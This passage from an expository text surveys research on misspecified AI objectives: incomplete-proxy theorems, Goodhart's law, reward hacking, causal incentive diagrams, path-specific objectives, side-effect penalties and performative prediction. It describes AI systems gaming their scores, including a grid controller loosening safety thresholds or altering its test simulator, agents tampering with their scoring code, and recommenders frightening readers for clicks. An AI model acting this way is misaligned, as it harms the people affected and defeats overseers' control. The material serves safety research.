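Putting the idle reporters to work on clicks doubles the value, even though the score ignores half of what matters. After that, the score can rise only if the last reporter doing informative work switches to clicks. That switch adds 0.16 to the value from clicks but loses the 1 that came from informative work, so optimisation does harm once there is no idle capacity left.

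Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalises the last step. If the optimiser settles at the highest score, every attribute that the score leaves out is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the optimiser could still raise the score by lowering that attribute a little and spending the freed resources on one that the score counts. The proof does not depend on $U$, so the result holds whether people care about the uncounted attributes a great deal or hardly at all, and in this sense it holds whatever the stated goal.

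The theorem shows that the outcome falls short of the best one, not that it is bad. In the example, the site ends at 3.16, well short of 4.47 but better than the 2 it started with. A proposition in *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which applies the same idea to language models, likewise shows only that a policy that is optimal for an incomplete reward is worse than the best policy for the complete one. Neither result shows harm in the ordinary sense of ending up worse off than before.

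### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns the more serious kind of harm. Its condition is that, for every level of value $u$, the set of states that the available resources allow and that are worth at least $u$ is *compact* (closed and bounded). Loosely, moving further and further in any one direction must eventually lead to states that need more than the available resources or are worth less than $u$. If this holds, the result applies to any continuous score that rises with the attributes it counts and leaves at least one out. For any $u$, however low, fully optimising such a score will push value down to $u$ or below, provided that the floor under some uncounted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, an optimiser can maximise some incomplete score without this happening.

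The proof starts from the state with the highest score among those worth at least $u$, which exists by compactness. From that state, the optimiser can lower an uncounted attribute, if it is not already at its floor, and use the freed resources to raise a counted one. The new state scores higher than any state worth at least $u$, so it is worth less than $u$. Once an optimiser gets close enough to the maximum score, every state it reaches is therefore worth less than $u$.

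The example of the ten reporters shows the effect if $b$ can go below zero, as a bank balance can, and each unit below zero takes 1 off the value. The score then keeps rising as $b$ falls, while the value keeps dropping. When $b$ is $-6$, $a$ is 16 and the value is $4-6=-2$. When $b$ is $-15$, $a$ is 25 and the value is $5-15=-10$.

Each condition matters. If informative work used no resources, cutting it would not raise the score, and an optimiser could leave it alone. If the optimiser stopped before reaching the maximum, it might stop at (9, 1). Compactness excludes cases where the trade stays worthwhile for ever. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives one in which $x+y$ may total at most 5, value is $x+2y$ and the score counts only $y$. Each unit moved from $x$ to $y$ loses 1 and gains 2, so the incomplete score leads straight to the best affordable state. Diminishing returns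 rule this out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the value that a little more of it would add, divided by the resources it would use:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}.$$

Suppose an attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and shrinks toward zero. Compactness then follows if the attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use, and if the resources needed to increase any attribute by one unit never get close to zero. At (9, 1) the sensitivity of $a$ is $\tfrac16$ and that of $b$ is $\tfrac12$, so a small shift of resources to clicks loses three times as much value as it gains.

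Neth objects that the theorem is in one way too weak. It shows that optimisation would be ruinous if some attribute's lower limit were low enough, but the actual limits may not be. In his example, about happiness and beauty, an optimiser that ignores beauty starts at a value of 4 and ends at about 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below zero. He also finds the theorem too strong, because its condition excludes every kind of value that has a lower limit. If nothing can be worse than $-100$, then the set of states worth at least $-100$ includes every feasible state, and it extends without limit towards lower attributes. An incomplete score can still do damage when value has a lower limit. Neth compresses the values in his example into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how the states rank, and the optimiser still ends in a corner that people like less than the middle.

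Compactness guarantees unlimited losses, but ordinary losses can occur without it. The theorem applies only to the long run and gives no rate, so it does not predict whether the damage will take a week or a century.

### Counting everything with the wrong weights

Adding the missing attributes to the score may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies scores that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off differently from the way people do. With ten reporters and a score of $2a+b$, informative work adds to the score, but moving a reporter from $b$ to $a$ always adds one more point. The optimiser therefore ends at (10, 0) again, with the same value of 3.16.

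The theorem covers any bounded set of feasible states. Every state where no attribute can rise unless another falls maximises some score that counts every attribute, so a badly weighted score can lead to the worst of these states. In the paper's example, a restaurant's software may sacrifice customers' satisfaction completely even though its score counts both satisfaction and the number of meals.

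Wrong weights can also be nearly harmless. If the news site's score is $2\sqrt a+\sqrt b$, the optimiser stops at (8, 2), where the value is 4.24, about 5 per cent below the best. The weights are wrong in the same way as before, but this score has diminishing returns. Cross and colleagues show that harmful scores exist, but acknowledge that they have not shown such scores to be likely. Showing that would require an assumption about which scores a training process tends to produce, and their model does not include one.

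### When a score and a goal can disagree

The results so far concern where an optimiser ends up. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any improvement in the score, at any stage, could make things worse. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total of the true reward under a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ the expected total of the score. The pair is *hackable* if the set of available policies contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

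$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

If no two policies are ranked in opposite ways, the pair is *unhackable*.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the score counts only the attic, the score and the owner's goal form a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable despite the missing kitchen, because a higher score never means fewer clean rooms.

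This safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans just the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The first scores higher (1 against 0.9), but the second is worth more to the owner (1.9 against 1). Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions by probability, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

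A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later occasions discounted. The score and the true reward are therefore both linear in those frequencies. If they differ in direction and policies can vary a little in every direction, some small change in policy will raise the score and lower the true reward. This also holds among policies that score close to the maximum, because they too can vary in every direction.

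Exceptions appear when the set of policies is finite, because there are gaps between the policies. As long as at least two of the policies differ in those frequencies, every true reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. A designer could find one by gradually changing the true reward until it is about to reverse a preference between two policies. At that point the changed reward ranks the two policies equally, which does not count as disagreeing with the true reward. The deterministic policies of a finite environment, which always do the same thing in the same situation, are one such finite set.

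However, hackability is a very strict test. A policy that solves climate change but scores badly at washing dishes is enough to make the dishwashing score hackable, but Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a flawed score led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

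### Goodhart's law and rare large errors

This problem is best known as *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. Most people know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it. Choosing the highest scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score, the relationship between the measure and the goal may break down at extreme values, the measure may correlate with the goal without causing it, and other people may game the measure.

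El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, state the law in a form that can be true or false. They write the measure as $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ the error, and ask what happens to $G$ among the cases with the highest $M$. An exam mark, for instance, is ability plus error. If errors are small and ordinary, the candidates with the top marks are still very able. If a few candidates have stolen the answers, they may make up most of the very top of the list.

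Whether stricter selection helps or harms depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. When large errors are common enough, stricter selection can become counterproductive surprisingly early. For such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is that a selector should not select more strictly than the top 49 per cent when the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

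In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the measure's errors are unrelated to the goal. They distinguish four outcomes as selection grows stricter. If the measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum, Goodhart's law does not apply. In the benign form, the measure stops distinguishing good cases from better ones at the top, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak form, the goal levels off below its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum.

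The benign form occurs when the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. If the goal's variance is 4, the error's is 1 and the two are unrelated, the expected value of the goal among cases above a high threshold is about 80 per cent of that threshold, so it keeps rising as the threshold rises. The strong form appears in an example where large errors are common and occur alongside low values of the goal, as in an exam where the weakest candidates are the most likely to steal the answers. In one version, doubling the pass mark cuts the expected ability of those who pass to about a quarter.

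The headline that looks like a button for closing the page is a dangerous kind of error. But designers seldom know in advance how common such errors are, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on this question.

### Stopping early

Real systems rarely maximise anything fully, and engineers often deliberately stop training early or penalise a system for moving far from its earlier behaviour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses both the danger of full optimisation and the benefit of limiting it. In the paper's model, catastrophe results from competence. A robot with a random, untrained controller will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe, whereas a highly capable robot that maximises a random reward function might change the world beyond recognition.

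Marklund and colleagues prove that a score which keeps a fully capable optimiser safe must carry a very large amount of information about what people want. The designer has to specify many good outcomes, because any particular one will probably turn out to be unattainable. For software that maintains a company's code, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. This is a strong assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout presumably dislikes the next. In an extension, the optimiser can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and they argue that the score must still carry an enormous amount of information.

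Their more hopeful result, "Goldilocks' Law", concerns an optimiser that chooses a distribution over policies $P$ to maximise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{score}]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

The last term measures how far $P$ has moved from the uninformed starting behaviour $P_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the pressure to optimise. Under a mild condition, some score and some level of pressure do better than the starting point, however little information the designer can supply. In the example of the ten reporters, an optimiser that stops at (9, 1) has doubled the value. It is hard to know when to stop, because somebody who watches only the score sees it rise from 9 to 10 and cannot tell that the value has fallen. Earlier experiments with language models had found similar rises and falls.

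Another approach is to judge a score by how well it tracks the true reward over ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires the two to correlate under a base policy, such as typical human driving, where higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. It counts a new policy as reward hacking only if the true reward falls below the base policy's level. By that standard, (10, 0) is acceptable for a site that began at (1, 1), but not for one that began at (5, 5). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses this idea to train a policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable true reward consistent with the assumed correlation.

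### Contracts with gaps

Economists found the same problem in contracts, which cannot specify what should happen in every circumstance because people make mistakes, drafting takes time, and courts cannot enforce terms that nobody can verify. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat a score as an *incomplete contract*, following earlier work by Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield. A builder whose contract does not mention the neighbour's fence still knows not to knock it down, and a court would probably agree, but the optimiser in the model has no such background to fill the gaps in its score.

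People often deal with incomplete contracts by renegotiating them or by forbidding certain kinds of damage, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies resemble both. One remedy is to hold every uncounted attribute constant. With $b$ fixed at 1, the optimiser stops at (9, 1), and any rise in the score is a real gain. But this requires protecting attributes nobody has listed, which is close to the original problem.

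The other remedy is to keep revising the score. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because an optimiser could destroy a great deal of an uncounted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one, and the only safe move would be to switch it off at once. In the basic model, for example, the news site could dismiss its informative reporter while eight others sit idle. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the optimiser is efficient, so it lowers an uncounted attribute only when it needs the resources. The designer can then count whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity and change the score as the sensitivities change. Starting from (9, 1), the designer would reward informative work, and value would rise until the site reached (5, 5), where the sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop. In general, revising the score while protecting the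 uncounted attributes leads to the best state the resources allow. All of this works only if the optimiser changes the world more slowly than people can react and does not interfere with their revisions.

A designer who revises the score cannot use the theorems to predict which harm will come first. Suppose the site has a third task, correcting errors, which the score also ignores. Eight reporters write for clicks, one writes to inform readers, and one corrects errors. Moving either of the last two to writing for clicks adds one point to the score, so either could move first. Both will eventually write for clicks, and the theorem holds for either order. Marklund and colleagues make a similar point about software that runs an electricity grid and is scored on avoiding outages. It might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, or alter the simulator that tests its code.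 The designer can forbid either one after noticing it, and "no single bad outcome is inevitable", but there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

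## Side effects that help the score and side effects that do not

The grid software in Marklund and colleagues' example would loosen its safety thresholds to reduce the outages it is scored on. The same software might also switch a noisy substation on and off all night and keep a village awake. Nobody asked for either effect. The loosened thresholds are a *sought side effect*, meaning one that raises the score, so there is an incentive to bring it about. The noise is an *incidental side effect*, meaning one that accompanies high-scoring behaviour but does not itself raise the score.

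The difference affects both forecasting and prevention. An observer who studies only the incentives has no reason to think of the village, and the harm may continue even after a designer removes an incentive. Researchers at DeepMind and Oxford have developed a way of diagramming decisions that helps separate the two kinds of effect.

### Drawing a decision

A *causal influence diagram* has three kinds of node. A square stands for a decision $D$, a diamond for the utility $U$, which is the score, and a circle for any other variable $X$. An arrow means one variable directly influences another, and an arrow into the decision means the agent can observe the variable it comes from before choosing. The arrows may not form a loop.

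Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, apply these diagrams to a recommender much like the news site's. Let $D$ be the posts that the program shows, $M$ the reader's original opinions, $O$ her opinions after reading, and $U$ her clicks. A simplified version has these arrows:

$$M\to D,\qquad M\to O,\qquad D\to O,\qquad D\to U,\qquad O\to U.$$

The program has some information about the reader's original opinions when it chooses posts. The posts can change those opinions, and her clicks depend on both the posts and her opinions after seeing them.

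The diagram shows only what can influence what. A full model also needs a function for every node except the decision. Each function determines its node's value from chance and the nodes with arrows into it. The decision has no function until the agent adopts a policy. An optimal policy maximises the expected value of $U$.

With a full model, one can ask what would have happened under a different decision. Let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would have had if the decision had been $d$. Then $U_{X_d}$ is the score if the agent keeps its actual decision but $X$ takes the value $X_d$. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. A recording might help students directly but also keep some at home. If the lecturer doesn't post it, one can still ask how the students would have done in the test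 with no recording but with the attendance that a recording would have produced. That combination never occurs, but it isolates the part of the effect that passes through attendance.

### When changing something helps the score

Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ by this comparison. It exists in a situation $o$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

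$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid o]\;\neq\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid o].$$

In words, the agent's influence on $X$ affects its expected score. "Instrumental" means $X$ matters as a means to the score.

An agent has a control incentive on $X$ only if influencing $X$ is both possible and useful. Illness among the students lowers attendance, but the lecturer cannot affect it and so has no control incentive on it. An earlier definition required only that the agent would gain if it could set $X$ at will. Carey and colleagues point out that, under that definition, a chess program has an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even when no move could bring this about.

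The diagram permits a control incentive on $X$ if and only if a chain of arrows leads from $D$ to $X$ and on from $X$ to $U$. If no chain leads from $D$ to $X$, the agent's decision cannot change $X$. If none leads from $X$ to $U$, changing $X$ cannot change the score. In both cases $U_{X_d}$ equals $U$, so there is no incentive.

For the converse, suppose such a chain exists. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every node on the chain copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The best decision is 1, which scores 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had under decision 0, that 0 would pass along the rest of the chain and make the score 0. The proof therefore shows only that at least one set of numbers on this diagram produces the incentive, which limits what anyone can infer from a diagram.

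In the recommender, the chain $D\to O\to U$ passes through the reader's opinions. Suppose ordinary headlines draw 10 clicks per hundred visits. Alarming headlines frighten readers and draw 30, but would draw only 20 if readers somehow stayed calm. The best policy is to show alarming headlines, which scores 30. Without the change in opinions it would score 20, so there is a control incentive on opinions, and frightening readers is a sought side effect that adds 10 clicks per hundred visits.

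### When the change only comes along with it

Everitt and colleagues propose a different score for the recommender. Instead of counting actual clicks, the designers could use a separately trained model to predict how many clicks the posts would get from a reader with her original opinions. Call this prediction $\hat U$. The arrows are now

$$M\to D,\qquad M\to O,\qquad D\to O,\qquad D\to\hat U,\qquad M\to\hat U.$$

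No arrow leads from $O$ to the score, so the program no longer has a control incentive on opinions. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, and therefore to choose posts that the reader would like.

But the arrow from posts to opinions remains, because changing the score doesn't change how people respond to what they read. With the numbers above, alarming headlines now score 20 and ordinary ones 10, so the program still shows the alarming ones. Readers become just as frightened as before, but their fear is now an incidental side effect rather than a sought one.

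*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) introduces a broader concept, the *impact incentive*, which covers an optimal agent's influence on a variable $X$ whether that influence helps the score or is only a side effect. The definition requires a baseline policy, such as always showing ordinary headlines, and a measure of distance between possible values of $X$. There is an impact incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy is expected to leave $X$ more than a chosen distance from where the baseline policy would leave it. The name can mislead, because the incentive is for behaviour that happens to change $X$, and $X$ itself need not affect the score.

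The graphical test is correspondingly weaker. A diagram permits an impact incentive on $X$ if arrows lead from $D$ to $X$ and from $D$ to $U$, even if none lead from $X$ to $U$. The decision must affect the score because otherwise every policy, including the baseline, would be optimal, and an optimal agent could leave everything as it would be under the baseline.

The man's dismissal over a gossip headline was a side effect that did not help the score, because the dismissal drew no clicks. A diagram can permit an impact incentive on his job while ruling out a control incentive, but only if whoever draws it includes his job as a node.

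An analyst can look for sought side effects by starting from the score and working backwards through its causes, asking at each step whether the system can influence them. This search may be long, but it is limited to things that affect the score. To find incidental side effects, the analyst has to start from the decision and work forwards through everything it affects, such as readers' sleep, their neighbours' reputations and the next local election. The score doesn't help the analyst choose which of these effects to follow, so finding incidental side effects takes knowledge of how the world is connected.

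### Taking the incentive away

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, observe that trying to fix a dangerous incentive by improving the score until it rewards the right outcome is sometimes hopeless or undesirable. Few people would want a company to write down which political opinions its recommender should encourage. The law may forbid a trading program from deliberately influencing a market price, even if its owner could say which price would be best. If a program can alter its own scoring code, a penalty for doing so may not work, because the altered code may no longer impose it.

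Farquhar and colleagues call such parts of the world *delicate*. It is hard to specify a reward for them, and deliberate influence on them can easily do harm. The proposed remedy, a *path-specific objective*, scores only those effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part. Let $Z$ be the delicate variables and $\bar a$ a harmless default action. The score for an action $a$ is then

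$$U_{a,\;Z_{\bar a}},$$

the utility of doing $a$ while $Z$ takes the values it would have had under $\bar a$. Cutting every chain from the action to $Z$ removes the control incentive on $Z$. Predicting clicks from the reader's original opinions is one version of this. Carey describes the agent's task as imagining that it cannot influence the delicate variable.

How much this helps depends on numbers that are not in the diagram. The table extends the news site example to three groups of readers, all with the same diagram. Each entry is the number of clicks per hundred visits.

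| Readers | Ordinary headlines | Alarming headlines, actual clicks | Alarming headlines, clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn to alarm from the start | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Drawn to alarm only once frightened | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Less inclined to click on anything once frightened | 10 | 5 | 20 |

Readers who were drawn to alarm from the start see alarming headlines under either score. The path-specific score works as intended for readers who are drawn to alarm only once frightened. Alarming headlines now score 5 and ordinary ones score 10, so the program stops showing these readers alarming ones. But the path-specific score harms readers who click less once frightened. Counting actual clicks gave the program an incentive to keep them calm, and without that incentive it starts to frighten them.

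The same table shows that a program can have a control incentive on an effect without that effect being the reason for its policy. The program has a control incentive on the opinions of both groups of readers. Carey proposes a finer test, *subtractive intent*, which asks whether the chosen policy would do no better than an alternative if it lost its influence on $X$. The choice of alarming headlines meets this test for readers drawn to alarm only once frightened, because without the fear those headlines would fall from 30 clicks to 5, below the 10 that ordinary ones earn. It does not meet the test for readers drawn to alarm from the start, because alarming headlines would still earn 20. Carey applies the test to a model of the agent's beliefs, which may be false.

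Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add a third condition. The delicate part must be *stable*, meaning that actions with some other purpose are unlikely to damage it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut when used as a mallet. Similarly, a website that makes people type a file's name before deleting it prevents accidents but not sabotage. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically and hear from many sides, but this is a hypothesis about people that the diagram cannot support. An investigator can refute stability by finding ordinary behaviour that does damage, but how to prove it remains an open problem.

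A path-specific objective is also hard to compute, because nobody can observe what a reader would click today if weeks of reading the site had not changed her opinions. Farquhar and colleagues report that experiments alone cannot determine the required quantities, except for effects over a single time step. Further assumptions can help. Carey cites Carroll and colleagues, who infer a user's changing opinions from gradual shifts in behaviour over long sequences of interaction. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor on posts offered one at a time, so that its predictions exclude the effects of earlier posts.

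Even when a path-specific objective works, the delicate variable can change. A reader may take up gardening because a recommender showed her a good article about it, and few people would want to prevent that. Carey recommends path-specific objectives when the worry is deliberate manipulation and some drift is acceptable.

### Penalising change

The alternative is to give the system an incentive to avoid the change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study scores of the form

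$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the action leads to, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures the deviation between them and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A robot crossing a room can avoid a vase at the cost of a few extra steps, so a moderate penalty is enough to make it go round. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the same penalty.

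An impact penalty can work where a path-specific objective fails. For readers who were drawn to alarm from the start, any penalty above 20 clicks for frightening them makes ordinary headlines the better choice for the agent. But the penalty works by adding an arrow from opinions to the score. Carey notes that this gives the agent a control incentive on the variable the designers wanted to protect, and that the agent will try to hold it near the baseline.

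How the agent responds to that incentive depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. The agent takes the dish off the belt because the starting state cannot be restored once the customer eats it. A news program with this kind of penalty would have a reason to calm readers who had just learned from the radio that their river was about to flood.

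Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this interference but can produce *offsetting*. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have fallen off the end and broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. Once the agent has collected its reward, it puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, the news program might collect clicks for a flood warning and then publish reassuring stories until its readers were as unprepared as before.

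Krakovna and colleagues therefore use a *stepwise* baseline, the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The penalty for each change applies only once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by undoing the change later. To catch delayed effects, such as putting a vase on a belt that will break it two steps later, the method simulates what would happen from the actual state and from the baseline if the agent did nothing more, and compares the results.

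The measure of deviation can create a bad incentive too. One simple measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state, which reaches its maximum after any irreversible change. A robot that has broken one vase would then pay nothing extra for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead counts how many possible states the agent has made harder to reach. If $R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states, then

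$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big).$$

For example, suppose a room has three vases that a robot can break but not mend. Ignoring the robot's position, there are eight combinations of whole and broken vases, all reachable while every vase is whole. Breaking one vase makes four combinations unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking all three leaves only one combination reachable, so the penalty is 0.875. The simpler measure gives a penalty of 1 in both cases.

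Krakovna and colleagues compared these designs by training a Q-learning agent in several small grid worlds. The stepwise baseline combined with relative reachability avoided interference, offsetting and indifference to the scale of damage. So did a related measure based on how well the agent could still pursue various other goals. They describe this as a minimum for a safe and useful agent and do not claim to have found every bad incentive a penalty can create.

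A general penalty also discourages beneficial changes. A site that succeeds in informing its readers changes their opinions, and the penalty will discourage this unless the designers can separate good changes from bad. As with path-specific objectives, it is difficult to establish what a particular reader would otherwise have thought. Carey suggests that designers could instead compare the overall distribution of opinions under the two policies, which experiments can measure. He considers penalties more suitable when designers have a clear idea of how a variable should behave and want to prevent any drift from it, even drift that others cause. His example is a recommender that protects its users from extremist material made by politically motivated creators. Such a system would manage what its users think, so it matters a great deal who chooses the baseline.

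### What the diagrams leave open

A designer can learn more from a missing chain of arrows than from one that is present, because a missing chain rules the incentive out if the diagram is right, whatever the numbers. A chain that is present shows only that the incentive is possible, and Carey says it is still unknown how often such an incentive actually exists. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so it could be worth one click in a million or half the company's revenue.

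The definition also leaves out the direction of the incentive. It requires only that two expected scores differ, so it covers both a system that gains by frightening readers and one that gains by keeping them calm. In the table, the diagram is the same for readers who are drawn to alarm and readers who click less once frightened, but the system's incentives are opposite. To call an effect sought, an observer must know that it raises the score, which takes measurement or at least a good guess.

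The arrows also have to describe causes. Suppose the site's records show that frightened readers click more. Fear may make people click, in which case frightening them is a way to raise the score. Or clicking on a lot of bad news may make people frightened, in which case their fear is incidental. The records fit both explanations. Everitt, Fox and colleagues hold in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model. The designers know some of the arrows because they built the system and chose its score. They may need experiments to find the rest. Carey observes that with enough experimental data, they may be able to measure the safety property directly, without the diagram.

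A diagram that is correct for a short period can also be wrong for a longer one. Suppose the makers of the news site retrain their click predictor every month on new records. Readers who became frightened in March click on alarming headlines more often in April, so in May the predictor gives those headlines higher scores. A diagram of the whole spring therefore includes a chain from changed opinions to the score, which a diagram of a single month lacks. If the program chooses its posts to maximise the total score over the spring, frightening people in March is again a sought side effect.

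Carey describes a related problem, which he credits to Paul Christiano, in which the same effect can count as sought or incidental depending on how much of a program is treated as the agent. A Q-learning program, like those in Calvano and colleagues' market, estimates how much reward each action will bring. An analyst can treat the whole program as an agent that chooses an action $D$, which affects the next situation $S'$, which affects the reward $R$. The chain $D\to S'\to R$ then permits a control incentive on $S'$. But the analyst can also treat only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate as the agent, with the estimate as its score. The estimate depends only on the current situation and the action, so the effect on $S'$ now counts as incidental. The program and its behaviour are the same in both descriptions, and its harmful effects on $S'$ may be just as finely tuned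 to the reward. When a score is a learned prediction, it seems safer to ask how the prediction was learned before concluding that an incentive has gone.

The basic method models one agent and treats everything else as a fixed environment. Carey notes that if another player can observe the agent's policy and respond strategically, the policy may have effects through routes that the original diagram omits. Two shops that watch each other's prices are an example. Assuming that the other player also acts in its own interest can rule out some incentives that the basic method would permit.

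Finally, the definitions assume that agents choose optimally. Carey gives the example of a combination lock that opens when both digits are 9. An agent that has set the first digit to 9 has a control incentive on the second, because setting it to 9 opens the lock. If the agent has set the first digit to 8, no choice of second digit can open the lock, so the incentive disappears. An analysis that assumes a correct first move can therefore attribute an incentive to an error-prone agent that doesn't have it. It can also identify a real incentive that a particular learning process never responds to.

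## Whether the learning process responds to an incentive

The second step of the argument about harm is that learning moves a system toward whatever its score rewards. The pricing programs that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared were a partial exception, since only one of the two updating methods led to price cuts. Forecasting is a simpler case. Its score is accuracy, which sounds harmless, and the calculation takes only a few lines.

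### A forecast that sells tickets

Suppose the news site publishes a probability $q$ that the town's summer fair will sell out. People buy sooner when they expect tickets to run short, so the forecast affects the event, and the true probability is $P=0.2+0.6q$. The forecasting program's score is its squared error, which it should keep low. The outcome counts as 1 if the fair sells out and 0 if it does not, and the expected squared error is

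$$P(1-P)+(P-q)^2.$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the fair is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. If forecasts had no effect on ticket sales, the program could reduce only the second term, and its best forecast would be that probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. Most work on such rules assumes that the forecast does not influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

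Here the forecast does influence the event, and the expected error becomes $0.2+0.2q-0.2q^2$.

| Forecast $q$ | Chance of selling out $P$ | Unpredictability $P(1-P)$ | Forecast's own error $(P-q)^2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Only a forecast of 0.5 is still true once people have read it, but it has the highest expected error. Forecasts of 0 and 1 have the lowest. Each is wrong by 0.2, but it makes the town easier to predict, which reduces the expected error by more than the miss adds. So there is an incentive to sway the town, although the score measures only accuracy.

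Whether a program responds depends on how it learns. One kind of learner looks at how often the fair has sold out and moves its forecast toward that frequency, treating the frequency as a fact about the world. It reduces $(P-q)^2$ with $P$ held constant, so its step is proportional to

$$2(P-q)=-0.8\,(q-0.5).$$

This always points toward 0.5. If the program retrains completely after each batch of fairs, a forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.74, then 0.644, then about 0.586. The distance from 0.5 shrinks by two fifths each time.

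A second kind of learner follows the gradient of the whole expected error, including the effect of $q$ on $P$. Its step is proportional to

$$-\frac{d}{dq}\big(0.2+0.2q-0.2q^2\big)=0.4\,(q-0.5).$$

The sign is now reversed, so a forecast that starts at 0.51 climbs to 1 and one that starts at 0.49 falls to 0. The gradient is zero at exactly 0.5, but even the smallest deviation from that point grows.

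Both learners are scored by the same rule in the same town. Ordinary training on past records works like the first, because it never calculates how the records would have looked under a different forecast. Reinforcement learning works like the second, because the return $G_t$ in the policy gradient formula includes the effects of the world's responses. A program that tries out forecasts and repeats those that scored well would come to choose 0.1 and 0.9 over 0.5, even without a model of ticket buyers.

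### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave these two end points names. Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, $\ell$ its loss on a case $Z$, and $\mathcal D(\theta)$ the distribution of cases that results when people act on the model's predictions. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that it brings about, and *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss once its effect on the data counts too:

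$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta),\qquad \theta_{PO}=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

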